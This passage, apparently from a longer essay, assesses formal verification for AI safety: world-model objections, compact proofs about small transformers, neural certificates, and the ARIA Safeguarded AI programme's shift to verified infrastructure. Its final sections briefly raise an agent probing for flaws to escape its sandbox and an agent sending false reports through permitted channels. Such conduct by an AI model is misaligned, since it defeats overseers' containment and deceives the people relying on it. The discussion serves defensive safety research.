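Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that a proof is about a model of the world and the model may be wrong. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson argues that even if they did, it would be very difficult to get models and initial-condition data accurate enough for a prover to derive strong guarantees. He adds that engineers have understood such limits for decades, and he is puzzled that leading advocates of verification mostly dismiss them.

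Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to run only with a proof of safety, so that terrorists can't use them to make a virus. An agent could plausibly prove today that a well-designed controller refuses every sequence on a given list, because that is a theorem about software. Proving that the machine never makes anything that could harm a person would require a theorem about human cells. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk that criticises this kind of proposal, compares what such proposals would require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Even unlimited proof search would not bring the second theorem closer, because we don't know enough biology.

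Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex and have three replies.

A model of the world can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, that bound is about 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. Cheaper proofs don't reduce ε, because that requires better knowledge of the world.

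Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to threaten humanity would need an accurate picture of the world to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that an accurate world model is possible. This inference is reasonable, but a neural network can predict well without containing anything that a person could audit or a proof assistant could use. They accept that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the model has to cover human behaviour. They suggest allowing each person in the model a whole set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. That is sound, but it weakens what anyone can prove. For example, no proof can show that a car will never hit a pedestrian if the model allows pedestrians to do anything.

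Their third reply, the most persuasive, is that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that regulators and critics can challenge them. This is a good reason to state assumptions formally, but a weaker reason to expect the proof to add much confidence if most of the doubt was about the assumptions to begin with.

An older version of the objection appears in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a safety proof based on current physics could lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues have a decent answer, which is that current theories are extremely accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. But they concede Dickson's point about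 initial conditions. Even with a perfect theory of physics, we could not work out from the theory alone whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on what human cells are like. Someone has to pay for laboratory observations to find out.

### Why a trained network is hard to prove things about

An AI system is itself a program, so it might be possible to prove something about it without modeling the world it acts in. Such proofs are still difficult because most current systems are neural networks, and the methods that made software proofs practical don't transfer to them easily.

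The programmers of a system such as seL4 divide it into functions, each with a purpose, and have reasons to think it works, which a verification team can turn into invariants. A language model consists of billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusted little by little to improve its outputs. Nobody assigned a purpose to any group of those numbers. One group may contribute to many unrelated behaviours, and in general every output depends on almost all of them. So there is no obvious way to divide the network into components with short specifications, and dividing programs that way was the main reason to hope that proof work would grow only in proportion to size.

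Exhaustive checking is no substitute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

Someone would also have to define a correct output. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the world and the person. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. Defining correctness is harder for a general-purpose assistant than for PDF files or web applications, because the assistant is meant to handle requests that nobody foresaw.

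Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful verified systems "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look far too messy to verify. Instead, one AI would convert what a network has learned into ordinary code, and another AI would prove the code correct. They argue that this need not reduce performance, since neural networks' advantage is how well they learn, and other programs can run just as efficiently once the learning is over.

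That may be true of a network that has learned a neat algorithm. It is much less clear for one that has learned to write essays, whose knowledge may not reduce to anything simpler than the network itself. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that converting one's own black-box knowledge into code might take human-level intelligence, in which case the method would arrive too late to help. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly favours using AI to build verified software, but he thinks this approach can't replace generally capable AI because it wouldn't be commercially competitive.

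Dalrymple and colleagues prefer to verify the network's outputs rather than the network itself. If each output must pass a verifier before it takes effect, the network can remain a black box. This sometimes makes the specification easier to write as well. Nobody can formally define correct pedestrian recognition, but "the car doesn't collide with anyone" is much easier to define for the whole vehicle. The drawback is that the guarantee again depends on a model of everything around the network.

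### Compact proofs

Some researchers have nonetheless proved theorems about trained networks directly. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, does this using mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithm a network has learned by studying its internal parts. The networks are transformers, the design behind language models, but they have a single layer and only the attention part. Their task is to return the largest of K numbers, the same task as the maximum function, whose proof took six obligations and covered lists of any length.

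The theorem about a network only puts a lower bound on its accuracy, the share of lists for which it gives the right answer. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. Researchers write a verifier program that takes the network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and returns a bound that holds in the worst case. They want the bound to be as close as possible to the true accuracy, and the computation, which is itself the proof, to be as short as possible.

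The simplest proof runs the network on every list and needs no explanation of how the network works. If each number can take 64 values, there are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers, which is few enough to check, but about a billion billion lists of ten.

Understanding how a network works allows a shorter proof. In a network like this, one part determines how much attention each number in the list receives, and another determines how an attended number affects the answer. If the explanation is that the network attends mostly to the largest number and then copies it, the verifier can check those two claims separately. For the first, it can compare the possible numbers two at a time, which takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 comparisons however long the list is. It then has to combine the results into a bound for whole lists.

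The combination loses information. When the largest number is only slightly larger than the next, the network may split its attention between them, and the verifier must assume that the smaller number pushes the answer in the worst possible direction. It counts a list as correct only if the network would be right even then. So if a network is right on 99% of lists but the verifier can confirm only 60%, the theorem guarantees only 60% accuracy. A longer computation could examine more cases separately and close some of that gap.

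Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding the network better yields shorter proofs. They also found that the gap between the bound and the true accuracy is a useful measure of whether an explanation is faithful, since a wrong explanation of the network gives a poor bound.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and the part left over has no pattern that a proof could summarise. Suppose 100 such leftovers each shift the answer by at most one unit. If their directions are random, they will mostly cancel and shift it by about ten units, but a worst-case proof has to allow for 100. In a deeper network, each layer would pass its errors to the next, and the bound could soon be worthless even if the network were almost always right. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case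 guarantees with guarantees about typical behaviour, which would be easier to get but would protect less against an adversary who searches for the exceptions.

These are toy networks. Gross and colleagues could not significantly shorten the part of the proof about how attended numbers affect the answer, and they learned nothing qualitatively new about the networks from the proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* lists further work with the method, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and by Jaburi and colleagues in 2025.

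AI-written proofs help only a little here. An agent can write the verifier program and prove that its bound is sound, but the length of the proof depends on how good the explanation of the network is. AI could help more by searching for explanations. The verifier scores each one automatically, much as the kernel checks attempted proofs when models learn to write them, so researchers could try thousands. That might extend compact proofs to somewhat larger networks. It would not help where the part of the network left unexplained has no structure, since there is no short explanation to find.

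Neural certificates are another option for networks that control physical equipment. Ammann suggests them in *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 statement of aims for a British research programme, because she doubts that anyone can find a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. The classical example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of the grid, like an amount of energy. If that number falls at every step until the grid reaches a safe condition, the grid is stable. The function serves the same purpose as an invariant for a loop. An AI can train a second network to act as the function, and a smaller program checks it. Checking the function takes much less work than finding it, but the result still depends on the equations for the grid.

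### How Safeguarded AI changed course

That programme is the largest test so far of the case for proving AI safe. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, backs it with £59 million. Dalrymple launched it and is now its technical adviser.

According to Ammann, the programme's director in May 2026, the original aim in 2024 was to use frontier AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. The hope was that this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does. The programme set aside £18 million to develop specialised machine learning for this.

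It cancelled that part late in 2025. In an interview, ARIA (2025) explained that a dedicated team had become much less valuable because many of the capabilities would probably arrive soon anyway. The money went into tools that let AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a related reason. The plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but frontier AI proved this wrong.

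The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It is due to end in late 2027. Cheaper proofs made the programme's tools more useful, but its original goal moved further away. Developers can decline to put their models behind a gatekeeper however cheap proofs become.

ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), suggests that the organisers expect ambitious proofs to remain expensive even as routine ones become cheap. Teams of two to four people receive roughly £2.5–3.5 million each and work in eight-week cycles, spending six weeks building and proving a component before a separate team attacks it for a week. ARIA expects an average computing budget of up to £200,000 per cycle, several times the estimated token bill for the CompCert port. A team that spent the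 full amount in each of eight cycles would use £1.6 million, around half its grant, making computing a cost on the scale of salaries.

### The software that AI runs on

ARIA's list of possible targets includes the AI inference stack, the software and hardware that run a trained model. Cheaper proofs do apply to this part of AI systems, because much of it is ordinary software with fairly clear specifications. People have already verified a compiler (CompCert) and a microkernel (seL4), and LARK's agents have verified short GPU programs. A sandbox, which confines a program to the files and connections it is allowed to use, is a similar target because it mainly enforces a list of permissions.

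| Component | Failure that a proof could rule out | Failure that would remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compiler | Correct source code becomes wrong machine code | The source code was wrong |
| Microkernel | A program reads another's memory through a bug in the microkernel | An operator gives the program access it shouldn't have |
| GPU program | The chip computes something other than the reference calculation, apart from rounding | The model's weights lead to harmful answers |
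| Sandbox | An agent escapes through a flaw in the sandbox's code | An agent does harm through a connection it is allowed to use |

The failures in the middle column matter because a capable agent looking for a way out of its sandbox can find bugs that ordinary testing misses, while a proof covers every input the agent could try. Some practical evidence comes from DARPA's HACMS programme, in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert teams on real vehicles, one of them a manned helicopter.

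A verified layer still depends on the layers beneath it, as lean-zip did on Lean's runtime. ARIA wants to extend proofs down through the compiled program to the hardware, but notes that processor makers usually describe their instructions only in long prose manuals, with ambiguities that surface when two implementations disagree. Someone has to write a formal model of these layers before proving anything about them, as the CompCert project did for C.

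Even complete success would leave most attacks possible. ARIA limits its claim to "pure cyber", attacks that work only by sending data to a machine. This excludes attacks that deceive staff, exploit misconfigured systems, tamper with suppliers, or use physical side channels such as a chip's power consumption. ARIA cites estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. It hires the attacking team because a specification can be incomplete and the assumptions behind a proof can fail in use.

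Ammann writes that, as proof search scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". For an AI agent, the most important specification is the list of what it may do. A verified sandbox can guarantee that an agent handling a company's e-mail never writes to an address outside the company, but the agent can still send a colleague a false report. Forbidding that would require a formal definition of a false report. People also want to give agents more permissions as they become more capable, and somebody has to decide on each one and check how it combines with the others.
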